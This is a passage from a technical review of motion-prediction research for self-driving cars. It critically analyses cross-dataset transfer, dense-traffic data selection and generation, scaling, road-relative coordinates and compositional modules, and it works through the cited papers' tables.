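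Yao suggests three reasons for the poor results on Argoverse 2: its tracks are noisier, the longer history made Waymo's training tasks easier, and the team had tuned all the models' settings for Argoverse 2. The settings seem the least likely reason, because poor settings should also have raised the Waymo-trained models' errors on Waymo, where most of them did well.

Experiments could test the other two reasons. Adding noise to Waymo's histories would show how much the models depend on clean tracks. Retraining on Waymo targets that still turn or brake after the 5-second mark would test the effect of easy training tasks.

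### Dense mixed traffic

Feng and colleagues found in 2024, using the UniTraj framework, that predictors lose considerable accuracy when tested on a dataset they weren't trained on, and that training on more varied data helps. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *HetroD*, used the same framework to test transfer to much less familiar traffic. They recorded 17.5 hours of drone video at six places in Taiwan, where scooters outnumber cars. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists make up 70% of the agents, compared with 11.5% in Waymo. Scooters filter between lanes, and road users often negotiate right of way informally.

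The table gives Brier-FDE, with a column for each model and its training dataset. SinD is another drone dataset with mixed traffic. Chen and colleagues used only 30% of Waymo's training data to save computation.

| Tested on | MTR, nuScenes | MTR, Waymo | MTR, SinD | MTR, HetroD | Wayformer, nuScenes | Wayformer, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.95 | 4.01 | 16.07 | 21.39 | 2.99 | 2.67 |
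| Waymo | 10.43 | 2.28 | 26.34 | 26.49 | 8.79 | 2.20 |
| SinD | 5.14 | 4.26 | 2.06 | 3.71 | 5.23 | 3.53 |
| HetroD | 6.76 | 6.71 | 3.30 | 0.44 | 9.37 | 10.75 |

A predictor can transfer well from one dataset to another but poorly in the reverse direction. Wayformer predicted nuScenes better after training on Waymo than after training on nuScenes itself (an error of 2.67 against 2.99), presumably because Waymo is larger and more varied. When Wayformer was trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo, its error was four times that of the Waymo-trained model.

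This asymmetry limits what a measure of similarity between datasets can predict. Chen and colleagues plotted the Waymo-trained Wayformer's internal scene descriptions in two dimensions, and Waymo and nuScenes scenes overlapped while HetroD scenes lay apart. That is consistent with how well this network transferred to the two other datasets. But the distance between two datasets is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why training on nuScenes works so badly for Waymo. A useful score would also have to reflect how much of the test data's variety the training data covers.

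The largest errors occurred when MTR was trained on drone data and tested on traffic recorded from cars. The software derives MTR's candidate destinations from the endpoints of the training tracks, so if the training traffic is slow, these destinations may be too close for a fast car. Chen and colleagues therefore gave MTR destinations from the test dataset, but a large gap remained. They conclude that the difference in viewpoint is the main cause, since a drone sees complete tracks while a car loses sight of agents hidden behind others.

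The table only partly supports that conclusion. In tests on HetroD, training MTR on SinD instead of Waymo halved the error, from 6.71 to 3.30. However, SinD, where 62% of road users are pedestrians or riders, resembles HetroD in its traffic as well as its viewpoint. In tests on SinD, training on HetroD gave only a slightly lower error than training on Waymo (3.71 against 4.26). Drone recordings of orderly car traffic would be a better test, because they would share HetroD's viewpoint but not its mix of road users.

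Chen and colleagues also split HetroD itself, which keeps the cameras, software and country the same.

| Training and test data within HetroD | MTR | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, same locations | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Different locations | 1.17 | 1.53 |
| Same locations, busy hours then quiet hours | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Both models' errors more than doubled at new locations. The models seem to benefit from having trained on a location, not only from having trained on almost the same moment. A random split can put nearly identical moments in both the training and test sets, which would make the error at familiar locations too low. However, splitting by hour leaves at least two hours between training and test recordings, and the errors are just as low as with a random split.

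For MTR, a new location added 0.73 to the Brier-FDE, while training on Waymo instead of HetroD added 6.27. The effect of a new location alone was therefore only about an eighth as large as the effect of changing datasets. The comparison is rough because the test scenes differ and the remaining error includes the effects of both unfamiliar driving customs and the change of viewpoint.

The result for busy and quiet hours is weak evidence about generalisation to denser traffic, because the models were trained on data from 7 to 9 in the morning and tested on data from 11 to 12, when traffic was sparser. If the sparser traffic was easier to predict, that could also have hidden a loss of accuracy. Training on the quiet hours and testing on the busy ones would measure how well the models generalise to denser traffic.

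In HetroD, errors were higher where traffic within 10 m was denser and more varied, and when the target came closer to colliding with another type of road user. The study combines density and variety in one score, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Two-wheelers were generally the hardest to predict. Pedestrians had the smallest errors in metres, mainly because they travel shorter distances.

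### Telling context from data processing

A gap between datasets is good evidence about scene context only if the experimenter has ruled out differences in processing. The most direct way to do this is to keep the processing constant and change the location, as in HetroD's split by location. The Shifts dataset allows this on a larger scale because, as Yao notes, all its data come from a single collection pipeline. To study the effect of roads, an experimenter should compare the familiar and unfamiliar cities in Shifts in dry weather, since rain may affect both the sensors and the drivers. The place and weather labels also make Shifts suitable for testing detectors, which flag unfamiliar scenes but don't improve the predictions.

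With two separate datasets, the experimenter can instead change the processing and keep the scenes. Suppose a model trained on Waymo has an error of 0.80 m on Waymo's validation scenes. The experimenter adds noise to the histories until the noise level matches Argoverse 2, and removes the extra points from straight lanes, but leaves the true futures unchanged. If the error rises to 0.95 m, processing alone can raise the error by 19%, because the roads and traffic are the same. If the error stays at 0.80 m, these two differences are unlikely to explain a large gap on Argoverse 2.

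Where the errors rise can also help identify their cause. A car driving at constant speed along an empty, straight road can be predicted almost entirely from its own history. If a model does much worse on such cars in the new dataset, noise or formatting is the likely cause. Unfamiliar roads, traffic or customs are more plausible causes if the errors rise mainly at junctions or when other road users are close by. The comparison should use cars travelling at similar speeds.

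A gap between public datasets probably overstates how much accuracy a company would lose by sending the same cars and software to a new city, where the streets and driving customs are new but the data processing changes little. A company that trains on public data and then deploys its own sensors will face the whole gap.

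## Changing the training data

If a predictor does badly in dense traffic or on unfamiliar roads, its developer can change the training data before changing the model. The options are to rebalance the existing scenes, generate artificial ones, record in new places, or collect much more data of every kind. Rebalancing uses only scenes already in the training set, so it is a remedy for subpopulation shift. Covering conditions outside the training range requires generating or recording new scenes.

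### Giving dense scenes more weight

Training minimises an average loss, and most scenes in that average are sparse. Suppose group $g$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the training set and has an average loss $L_g$. With a weight $w_g$ for each group, the training loss is

$$L = \frac{\sum_g \pi_g w_g L_g}{\sum_g \pi_g w_g}$$

Ordinary training gives every scene a weight of 1 in the loss, and reweighting raises the weight of rare groups. If dense scenes make up 10% of the data, for example, giving each a weight of 2.25 raises their share of the total weight to 20%. Duplication, which adds extra copies of the dense scenes to the training set, has the same average effect. Neither method adds information, and a model that sees the same few scenes many times may memorise them.

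Discarding sparse scenes can achieve the same balance, and it also shortens training. Den-TP, Yang and colleagues' selection method, does this in four steps.

1. Train the predictor briefly on all the data. Five passes worked best in their tests.
2. Sort the scenes into groups by agent count, with a fixed width such as ten agents.
3. Divide a fixed budget of scenes among the groups, starting with the densest.
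4. Where a group is larger than its allowance, choose scenes by comparing their gradients.

For the third step, number the groups from 1 (sparsest) to $K$ (densest), and let $B$ be the budget still unspent. Group $k$ receives

$$n_k = \min\left(|\mathcal{D}_k|,\ \lfloor B/k \rfloor\right)$$

scenes, where $|\mathcal{D}_k|$ is its size. The software then subtracts $n_k$ from $B$ and moves to the next group down. The term $B/k$ is an equal share for each of the $k$ groups still to fill, so whatever a small group leaves unspent goes to the sparser ones.

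Suppose four groups hold 120, 60, 15 and 5 thousand scenes, and the budget is 100 thousand.

| Group | Available (thousands) | Budget left | Equal share | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (densest) | 5 | 100 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 95 | 31.7 | 15 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 (sparsest) | 120 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The two densest groups now make up 20% of the data instead of 10%, although they contain exactly the same scenes as before.

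The rule fills the budget only if the sparsest groups are large. With groups of 10,000, 175,000, 10,000 and 5,000, from sparsest to densest, it would keep 10,000, 42,500, 10,000 and 5,000 and leave a third of the budget unused. This is worth checking for when reimplementing the method, especially with narrow groups, since few scenes may have fewer than five agents.

On Argoverse 1, Den-TP halved the training set and raised the share of scenes with at least 40 agents from 14.8% to 29.7%, so it must have kept practically every such scene and discarded about 59% of the others. Weighting scenes with at least 40 agents by about 2.4 in the full dataset would give the same balance.

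### Choosing which sparse scenes to keep

The fourth step tries to keep a varied selection of scenes. For each scene $j$, the software calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted paths, which shows how the prediction would have to change to reduce the error. It then multiplies the gradient, element by element, by the decoder's internal description of the scene to get a vector $g_j$. Scenes from which the model would learn similar things should have vectors that point in similar directions.

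The software then picks scenes one at a time, always taking the one with the lowest score

$$P(j) = \sum_{i \in \text{kept}} \cos(g_i, g_j) - \sum_{i \in \text{not kept}} \cos(g_i, g_j)$$

The first sum penalises similarity to scenes already kept. The second rewards similarity to the remaining scenes, so that a scene unlike any other isn't kept too early.

As an invented example, take three scenes of cars following each other (A, B and C) and two left turns (D and E). The cosine similarity is 0.9 between scenes of the same kind and 0.1 between scenes of different kinds. If we leave out each scene's similarity to itself, which affects all candidates equally, A, B and C start with a score of −2.0, and D and E with −1.2. The software picks the scene with the lowest score, so it starts with one of the first three, say A. The scores of B and C then rise to −0.2 and those of D and E to −1.0, so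 the second pick is a left turn. The third is another car-following scene.

Density balancing and gradient selection both helped. In one set of experiments, HiVT had a minADE of 0.741 m when trained on a random half of the data. Balancing alone lowered this to 0.729 m, gradient selection alone to 0.724 m, and the two together to 0.704 m. Den-TP keeps nearly all the dense scenes, so gradient selection mainly affects which sparse ones remain.

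### What Den-TP achieves on dense scenes

On all Argoverse 1 test scenes, HiVT's minADE was 0.706 m after training on the Den-TP half and 0.695 m after training on all the training data. The next table gives minADE in metres and adds results by agent count, including HPNet's, which Yang and colleagues report in their supplement.

| Model and training data | All scenes | Under 40 agents | 40 or more | 60 or more | 80 or more |
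|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT, all data | 0.695 | 0.700 | 0.950 | 1.248 | 1.450 |
| HiVT, random half | 0.750 | 0.734 | 0.997 | 1.287 | 1.638 |
| HiVT, Den-TP half | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.962 | 1.219 | 1.373 |
| HPNet, all data | 0.647 | 0.611 | 0.875 | 1.111 | 1.596 |
| HPNet, random half | 0.687 | 0.652 | 0.932 | 1.267 | 1.649 |
| HPNet, Den-TP half | 0.661 | 0.630 | 0.878 | 1.110 | 1.574 |

Den-TP clearly beats a random half of the data, but its advantage over the full dataset is small. In scenes with at least 80 agents, it lowered HiVT's error by 5% and HPNet's by 1% compared with the full dataset. In scenes with at least 60, HiVT improved by 2% and HPNet did not improve. Over all scenes with 40 or more agents, both models were slightly worse than with the full data. The drop in joint error on dense scenes described earlier was relative to a random half.

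The HiVT rows are also inconsistent. Every scene has either fewer than 40 agents or at least 40, so the overall error must lie between the errors of those two groups. But HiVT's overall error with all the data, 0.695 m, is lower than both. The results by density must therefore come from a different training run or set of test scenes. HPNet's figures are consistent, with about 14% of test scenes having 40 or more agents, so its smaller gains are safer to rely on.

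Scenes with at least 80 agents are so rare in Argoverse 1 that a gain of 1% on them could easily be chance.

### Duplication and reweighting

Yang and colleagues also compared Den-TP with simpler ways of changing the balance, using HiVT on Argoverse 1.

| Training data | Scenes | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, dense scenes duplicated | 220,000 | 0.718 | 1.106 | 0.115 |
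| All data, dense scenes reweighted | 190,000 | 0.715 | 1.108 | 0.114 |
| All dense scenes, others at random | 95,000 | 0.724 | 1.111 | 0.117 |
| Random half | 95,000 | 0.750 | 1.175 | 0.126 |
| New random half in each pass | 95,000 | 0.752 | 1.189 | 0.130 |
| Den-TP | 95,000 | 0.706 | 1.074 | 0.110 |

*Den-TP* concludes that duplication and reweighting amplify redundancy, but its table shows only that they raise the average error, from 0.695 m with ordinary training to 0.718 and 0.715 m. Some increase is expected when training gives more weight to rare scenes. The comparison leaves out the error on dense scenes, which is what matters to a developer concerned about crowds. The omission is odd, because *Den-TP* itself argues that overall averages hide performance in dense traffic.

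Reweighting could be better than Den-TP in dense traffic and still have a higher overall error. Reducing the error by 0.15 m on the densest 2.5% of scenes would lower the overall error by less than 0.004 m, while the gap between the two methods in the table is 0.009 m.

The model given a new random half in each pass trains on nearly every scene over dozens of passes, yet it did no better than the model restricted to one fixed half. Missing scenes are therefore probably not the reason random halves give higher error. A more likely reason is that a half-size dataset gives half as many training updates for the same number of passes. Consistent with this, HiVT's training time fell from 7.78 to 4.20 hours on the Den-TP half. To separate the effects, an experimenter could train on each dataset for the same number of updates and include the full dataset with a weight of 2.4 on dense scenes. If the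 reweighted model matched Den-TP in dense traffic, the balance of dense and sparse scenes would explain the result, and the choice of sparse scenes would matter only for average accuracy.

So far, the clearest benefit of Den-TP is shorter training time. Selecting the data with HiVT took 2.17 hours, and selection and training together took 18% less time than training on the full dataset. For HPNet, which takes 307 hours to train on the full dataset, the saving exceeded 100 hours. A subset selected using HiVT also worked as well for training HPNet as one selected using HPNet.

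Den-TP does not test extrapolation, because dense scenes stay in the training set. A simple experiment could test whether rebalancing also helps with extrapolation, by withholding all scenes with more than 60 agents from training and rebalancing the rest towards scenes with 40 to 60. If rebalancing reduced the error on the withheld scenes, that would show that training on more scenes near the edge of the range helps beyond it. It would be better to group scenes by the number of agents near the target, because HiVT and HPNet attend only to agents within 50 m, and a high total count may include many agents outside that range.

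### Generating denser traffic

Generated scenes can contain more agents than any recording, but it is difficult to make the extra agents behave like real road users. Generators that learn from recordings tend to reproduce the usual sparse traffic, so *HiD²* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses explicit rules instead.

Their generator starts from a real scene and cuts each lane into cells 4 m long. Each cell is either free or occupied by a recorded or generated agent. The software places new vehicles in free cells and moves them from cell to cell, so a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s spends 0.4 seconds in each. Lanes that turn left or right have their own speed profiles. After a preset time, a vehicle changes lane if the neighbouring cell and the cells directly in front of and behind that cell are free. A vehicle with another in its path overtakes if there is enough space, and otherwise stays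 in its lane. Finally, the software replaces the steps between cells with smooth curves and limits how sharply they bend.

The team took scenes with more than 40 agents and added ten vehicles to each. This produced 55,000 dense scenes for Argoverse 2 and 20,000 for Argoverse 1, along with smaller sets of turns, lane changes and overtaking.

Recorded agents always have priority and never react. If a generated car pulls into a lane, the recorded car behind it continues exactly as it did on the real road. The lane-change rule allows this with a single free cell between the two cars, which puts their centres about 8 m apart, close enough that many real drivers would brake at city speeds.

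What a predictor learns from such a scene depends on which agent it is trained to predict. If the target is a recorded agent, its path was recorded without the new vehicles, so the model learns that they don't matter. That might reduce its reliance on irrelevant agents, as the random agent dropping described earlier might, though here agents are added instead of removed. But the model learns nothing about yielding in dense traffic, and it may learn that drivers ignore a car that cuts in. If the target is a generated vehicle, the model learns the generator's rules.

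Yang and colleagues tested realism by measuring acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), collisions and driving off the road. Their generated Argoverse 2 scenes score about as well as the recordings or better. In an average generated scene, 5.1% of vehicles collide, compared with 7.2% in the recordings. Real traffic doesn't have collisions at that rate, so much of the recorded figure presumably reflects errors in the size and position of the vehicles. A generator that keeps its vehicles in separate cells will have a lower collision rate without being more realistic. The measures show that each vehicle's motion is plausible, but none of them covers how vehicles respond to each other. An experimenter could test this by taking generated and recorded scenes of equal density and comparing the gaps that drivers accept and how hard the driver behind then brakes.

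The team then trained QCNet and another predictor, DeMo, on 50,000 scenes of one kind or the other. The table gives minADE on 5,000 test scenes of each kind.

| Model and training data | Argoverse 2 test (m) | Generated test (m) |
|---|---|---|
| QCNet, Argoverse 2 | 0.845 | 0.925 |
| QCNet, generated | 0.849 | 0.835 |
| DeMo, Argoverse 2 | 0.745 | 0.823 |
| DeMo, generated | 0.765 | 0.779 |

Training on generated scenes reduced accuracy on real ones only slightly, perhaps because most agents in each generated scene come from recordings. The 5 to 10% improvement on the generated test scenes is weak evidence that predictions would improve in real dense traffic, since the same generator produced both the training and the test scenes.

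A second experiment added the generated scenes to the Argoverse 2 training set. On test scenes with more than 50 agents, minADE fell by 0.7% for QCNet and 1.6% for DeMo. On those with more than 90, it fell by 1.9% for QCNet and 7.9% for DeMo. Yang and colleagues don't specify whether these test scenes are recordings or include generated agents. If some are generated, part of the gain again comes from training on the same generator's output.

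Even the gain on recordings could come from repeating dense recordings in the training data, since each generated scene contains a copy of one. Testing this requires a control that adds the same 40-agent scenes a second time without the ten new vehicles. Any improvement beyond that control would come from the generated traffic.

QCNet also lost little accuracy in denser scenes, so the generated data had little to correct. Trained without that data, it had a minADE of 0.728 m in scenes with more than 50 agents and 0.745 m in those with more than 90, a rise of 2%. By contrast, HiVT's error on Argoverse 1 rose by half between scenes with at least 40 agents and those with at least 80. A more demanding test would train on real scenes with at most 50 agents plus generated scenes with up to 90, and measure the error on real scenes with more than 50. That would show whether generated agents can substitute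 for dense traffic missing from the recordings.

### Recording in more places

New recordings avoid invented behaviour. *DeepUrban* (Selzer and Flohr, 2026) used drones to record four places, three in Germany and one in San Francisco. The busiest, Munich Tal, is a junction next to a pedestrian area, with up to 50 agents within 20 m. The other German sites are a parking area in Sindelfingen and a quieter junction in Stuttgart.

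They trained a predictor called ScePT on different combinations of these recordings and nuScenes. It predicted a single path, and the table gives its final error after 4 seconds on nuScenes. The collision score measures how often predicted paths come too close to each other, so lower is better.

| Training data | Vehicle FDE (m) | Pedestrian FDE (m) | Vehicle collision score | Pedestrian collision score |
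|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.00 | 1.04 | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Munich | 3.05 | 0.99 | 0.055 | 0.158 |
| nuScenes and Munich | 1.67 | 0.98 | 0.025 | 0.184 |
| nuScenes and all German sites | 1.73 | 0.93 | 0.020 | 0.180 |
| nuScenes and all four sites | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.026 | 0.217 |

Adding training data from Munich cut the prediction error for vehicles by 44%. Adding data from three more sites didn't reduce it further, although the error for pedestrians fell by another 5%.

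It is also unclear whether dense traffic caused the gain. The original nuScenes training set had only 500 scenarios, and Munich added 505. By Selzer and Flohr's counts, the Munich data contain roughly 4,900 tracks of agents other than pedestrians and riders, compared with about 3,300 in nuScenes, so the combined model had more than twice as many vehicles to learn from. The model trained on Munich alone predicted nuScenes vehicles almost as well as the one trained on nuScenes, which suggests that 500 nuScenes scenarios were too few for ScePT. Adding a similar number of scenarios from the quieter Stuttgart junction would show how much of the 44% gain came from extra data alone.

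ScePT is poorly suited to studying crowds because it divides a scene into small groups and models interactions within each. Selzer and Flohr used groups of at most four agents, so in Munich, where dozens of people may surround a car, the model could handle only a few at a time. It also left out cyclists and motorcyclists.

Selzer and Flohr found that the model predicted more passive driving after training on data from Munich, where traffic often has to slow or stop. This shift, which seems to come from the training data, would help on nuScenes if the original model had predicted speeds that were too high. It might make predictions worse on faster roads, so researchers should break down the errors by speed before adding dense city traffic to a general training set.

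Training on more places did not always help in San Francisco, the one site outside Germany. A model trained only on Munich had a vehicle FDE of 0.80 m there. Adding Sindelfingen and Stuttgart raised it to 0.98 m, and adding recordings from San Francisco itself lowered it to 0.60 m. The San Francisco validation set has only about 21 scenarios (a tenth of 211), so the rise could be chance. The benefit of local recordings is more plausible, since HetroD's split by location also showed much lower errors at familiar sites.

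### Is variety worth more than volume?

Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, claims that varied locations matter more than the number of scenes. The experiment uses a world model, a network that learns to predict how a scene will develop in terms of its own internal vectors. Its error is a surprise score:

$$s = \frac{1}{d}\lVert z_{\text{pred}} - z_{\text{target}} \rVert^2$$

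Here $z_{\text{pred}}$ is the vector the model predicts for the later part of the scene, $z_{\text{target}}$ is the vector it computes after receiving that part, and $d$ is their length. Jaiswal trained on nuPlan, Argoverse 2 or both, and measured the average surprise on Argoverse 2 validation scenes.

| Training data | Scenes | Surprise | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 63,000 | 0.273 ± 0.008 | 3 |
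| Both | 63,000 | 0.228 ± 0.015 | 3 |
| Argoverse 2 | 200,000 | 0.264 | 1 |
| Both | 263,000 | 0.236 ± 0.009 | 3 |

With 63,000 scenes, training on both datasets lowered the surprise by 16.5%. But the test scenes come from Argoverse 2, and so would about 76% of a random sample from the mixed training pool of 63,000 nuPlan and 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenes. The comparison therefore shows mainly that training on scenes from the same dataset as the test scenes helps. It does not show how the model would perform in a city absent from its training data. Jaiswal also counts each dataset as one geography, although nuPlan covers four cities and Argoverse 2 covers six.

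The claim that variety of training data matters more than volume depends on the third row, where the model had higher surprise than the one trained on the small mixture, despite training on more than three times as many scenes. That model was trained only once, and the run became unstable, so Jaiswal presents it as a reference point and expects a lower learning rate to work better.

A more basic objection is that each model calculates surprise in its own internal units, so scores from separately trained models are hard to compare. Halving all of a model's vectors would cut its score to a quarter without improving its predictions, and a 9% difference in typical vector size would account for the whole 16.5%. Displacement errors, by contrast, are all in metres. The world model also receives no map, so it can respond to unfamiliar roads only through the way agents move on them.

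A fair test of the claim would keep the test city out of the training data. Using Argoverse 2, an experimenter could train one predictor on 20,000 scenes from a single city and another on 5,000 scenes from each of four cities, then compare their minFDE in a fifth city. Training a third predictor on 60,000 scenes from the single city, if it has that many, would show whether more scenes can make up for less variety. Repeating the experiment with different cities in each role would guard against a test city that resembles one of the training cities.

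### More data of every kind

The best evidence on volume comes from Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, on recordings from 447,000 hours of driving. The models predict up to eight agents jointly, treating each small movement as a token that follows from the previous ones, as a language model does with words. The loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ and training examples $D$ roughly as

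$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $E$ is the part that no amount of training removes, and the other constants come from fitting the results. More data reduces only the last term, so a model that is too small will gain little from it.

A fixed amount of computation must be divided between a larger model and more training examples. As the computation $C$ grows, the best model size grows as $C^{0.63}$ and the best number of examples as $C^{0.44}$. With ten times the computation, the best model would therefore be about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. At equal computation, the best motion model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues attribute this partly to the amount of data needed to cover uncommon driving situations.

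Prediction error in metres also fell steadily as computation increased, as did the number of failures when the models drove a simulated car. All these tests used driving of the same general kind as the training data, so they show that scale improves accuracy in distribution. Baniodeh and colleagues leave the effect of the geographic mixture to later work.

More data should still help with rare scenes that a fleet does encounter. If the mixture stays constant, ten times as much data contains ten times as many dense scenes. Waymo's dataset yields 541 million training examples. If only 1% of them were dense, that would be 5.4 million, about 17 times the size of Argoverse 1. Many of these examples overlap, because the team cut about nine from each 30-second recording, but a shortage of dense scenes is a bigger problem for public datasets than for a large company. More data also made MultiPath++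 less sensitive to irrelevant agents in the deletion tests described earlier.

Adding more data is a less reliable way to improve predictions in places the fleet never visits. Yao and colleagues trained models on more than twice as many scenes from Waymo as from Argoverse 2, but the Waymo models did not transfer consistently better. A smooth curve for the average loss also does not imply that predictions improve at the same rate in every case. Baniodeh and colleagues found different rates for the self-driving car and for other vehicles, and the rates for dense or unfamiliar scenes may differ too.

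Before paying for more recordings, an experimenter can measure how much extra data helps by training one model on a tenth of the existing data and another on all of it, then testing both on seen and unseen scenes. Suppose the tenfold increase cuts the error from 1.00 to 0.80 m on seen scenes, but only from 1.50 to 1.40 m on unseen ones. If the unseen error kept falling by the same proportion with each tenfold increase, reaching 1.20 m would take about 170 times as much data as the full set. Recording in a few places like the unseen ones would almost certainly cost less.

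## Changing the model or the training loss

Besides changing the training data, a developer can change the network or its training loss so that more of what the network learns carries over to new scenes. Each change relies on some pattern being the same in the training scenes and the new ones. Road-relative coordinates, for example, help only if drivers follow a curved lane much as they follow a straight one. If the pattern doesn't hold in the new scenes, the change may have no effect or make predictions worse.

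### Describing positions relative to the road

A driver who keeps to the middle of an unfamiliar bend is doing something ordinary, but the car's $x$ and $y$ coordinates may trace a curve that never occurred in training. Frenet coordinates remove this novelty by measuring the distance $s$ along a reference lane and the offset $d$ to its left. If $\mathbf{r}(s)$ is the point $s$ metres along the centreline and $\mathbf{n}(s)$ is a vector of length one pointing left from there, the car's position is

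$$\mathbf{p} = \mathbf{r}(s) + d\,\mathbf{n}(s)$$

The software finds the nearest point on the centreline to get $s$ and $d$. The network predicts their future values, and the formula turns these back into positions on the map.

Suppose a lane starts at the origin, heading along the $x$ axis, and bends left in a circle with a radius of 50 m. A car that stays 1 m left of the centreline for an eighth of the circle ends at $(34.6, 15.4)$. In Frenet coordinates, it ends at $s = 39.3$ and $d = 1$. A car that has gone equally far along a straight lane is at $(39.3, 1)$ in both systems. The two cars end 15 m apart in ordinary coordinates but at the same point in Frenet coordinates.

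Ye and colleagues proposed this remedy in the study that clustered Argoverse recordings into ten groups. In *STraj*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues later ran the official code on a different test, which measured transfer between the two cities in Argoverse 1. The table gives six-path minADE and minFDE in metres.

| Predictor and transfer | Ordinary coordinates | Frenet coordinates | Trained in the test city |
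|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN, Miami to Pittsburgh | 1.34 / 2.67 | 1.36 / 2.58 | 0.87 / 1.49 |
| LaneGCN, Pittsburgh to Miami | 2.08 / 4.82 | 1.55 / 3.68 | 0.87 / 1.42 |
| HPNet, Miami to Pittsburgh | 1.09 / 2.28 | 1.02 / 2.39 | 0.76 / 1.22 |
| HPNet, Pittsburgh to Miami | 1.96 / 3.89 | 1.68 / 3.12 | 0.79 / 1.35 |

Frenet coordinates clearly helped models trained in Pittsburgh when they were tested in Miami. They cut LaneGCN's minADE by 25% and HPNet's by 14%, though both errors stayed far above those of models trained in Miami. For models trained in Miami and tested in Pittsburgh, the changes were small, and one measure improved while the other worsened. The gain in Miami also depends on the number of paths, because LaneGCN's single-path minADE rose slightly, from 2.68 to 2.74 m.

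The models trained in Miami transferred better even without Frenet coordinates. Compared with training in the test city, training in the other city raised LaneGCN's minADE by 54% on Pittsburgh scenes and by 138% on Miami scenes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Miami's larger numbers of agents and lane segments, which are spread more evenly across scenes. The result fits the idea that training on crowded scenes prepares a model for sparse ones better than training on sparse scenes prepares it for crowded ones, but the two cities differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove it.

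Frenet coordinates depend on a correct reference lane. Before a junction, the software has to choose a lane without knowing where the car will go. If it picks the lane that goes straight on and the car turns, $d$ grows by many metres within seconds, a pattern that may be rare in the training data. A centreline drawn 1 m out of place shifts every $d$ by 1 m. Car parks have no suitable lane, and the scooters in HetroD often ride between lanes. The coordinates can also be undefined on the inside of a tight bend, because the centre of a circular bend is equally close to every point on it and so has no single value of $s$.

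The coordinates also omit the lane's curvature, which drivers use to choose their speed. A car can hold 15 m/s on a straight lane, but on the 50 m bend that speed would cause a sideways acceleration of 4.5 m/s², nearly half that of gravity. Most drivers would slow down, and a network that receives only $s$ and $d$ cannot predict this. Adding the curvature to the input solves this problem but makes the predictions depend on the shape of the road again.

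### Recombining what the network has learned

In *LongComp*, Stoler and colleagues added two components to MTR to help it predict new pairings of familiar contexts, such as a left turn across traffic.

The first component is a set of small networks, called modules, arranged in 3 layers of 12. MTR's encoder describes the target agent's situation by a vector $h$, and every module in the first layer receives a copy. In later layers, module $j$ receives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs:

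$$u_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} g_{ij}^{(l)}\, m_i^{(l)}\!\left(u_i^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $m_i^{(l)}$ is module $i$ in layer $l$ and $u_i^{(l)}$ is its input. A separate gating network computes the weights $g$ from the agent's ego and social contexts, each compressed to 16 numbers. A final linear layer produces a new vector $h'$ for MTR's decoder. If one module specialised in turning and another in judging gaps, the gating network could combine them for the left turn across traffic, but the design does not force the modules to specialise in this way.

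The second component is a single linear layer that estimates, from $h'$, how large the Kalman filter's error will be after 2, 4 and 6 seconds. During training, the true error can be computed from the recorded future. The layer is included because training it should make $h'$ carry information about how difficult the situation is, rather than for the estimate itself. Together, the two components add fewer than 100,000 parameters to a model of 2.5 million.

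The table gives minFDE on seen and unseen cases, with each version's gap measured against its own seen error.

| Version of MTR | New pairings (m) | Gap | New contexts (m) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 4.63 / 4.99 | 8% | 4.33 / 5.15 | 19% |
| Modules only | 4.63 / 4.94 | 7% | 4.41 / 5.13 | 16% |
| Difficulty estimate only | 4.37 / 4.85 | 11% | 4.52 / 5.17 | 14% |
| Both | 4.41 / 4.84 | 10% | 4.28 / 5.01 | 17% |

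Stoler and colleagues report that the full method cut the average gap over three error measures from 5.0% to 2.8% for new pairings, and from 14.7% to 11.5% for new contexts. These gaps are measured against the unmodified model's error on seen data for every version. If the improved model is instead compared with its own error on seen data, the average gap for new pairings grows from 5.0% to about 7%, and the minFDE gap from 7.8% to 9.8%. The average gap for new contexts still shrinks, but only to about 13%.

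The method did reduce minFDE on unseen cases by about 3% on both test sets, which would benefit a planner regardless of the change on seen cases. The recalculation undermines a narrower claim, that the method brought performance on new pairings closer to performance on familiar ones. On the new-pairings split, minFDE fell by 5% on seen cases and 3% on unseen ones, so the components mostly made MTR a better predictor in general. This fits poorly with the idea behind the modules, which were supposed to help most with new pairings. On new contexts, however, the error fell more on unseen cases than on seen ones.

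The results for each component alone also raise doubts. For new pairings, the difficulty estimate alone gave almost the whole gain. For new contexts, it made both errors worse and the modules alone hardly changed the unseen error, yet the combination was better than either. The components may help there only when combined, but the results include no repeated runs, and a 0.14 m difference in an error of about 5 m could be chance.

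A fairer test of the modules would feed the same 32 context numbers straight into MTR, because the information in them, such as closing speeds, may matter more than how the modules process it. The scoring may also overstate the benefit of estimating difficulty. It averages errors over classes of Kalman difficulty, the same quantity that the extra layer learns to estimate, so an ordinary average over all cases could show a different gain. In scenes more crowded than any in training, the gating network could also receive a social context outside the range it was trained on.

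### Separating stable relations from accidental ones

Several methods, usually called causal or invariant, try to make a predictor rely on relations that hold everywhere, such as drivers slowing down for a car directly ahead. Other relations, such as a link between parked cars and slow traffic, may hold only on the streets where the recordings were made.

Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli, in *CaDeT*, split the attention step in two. If $z_j$ is the attention score of neighbour $j$, the model computes two sets of weights:

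$$\alpha^{C} = \text{softmax}(z), \qquad \alpha^{S} = \text{softmax}(-z)$$

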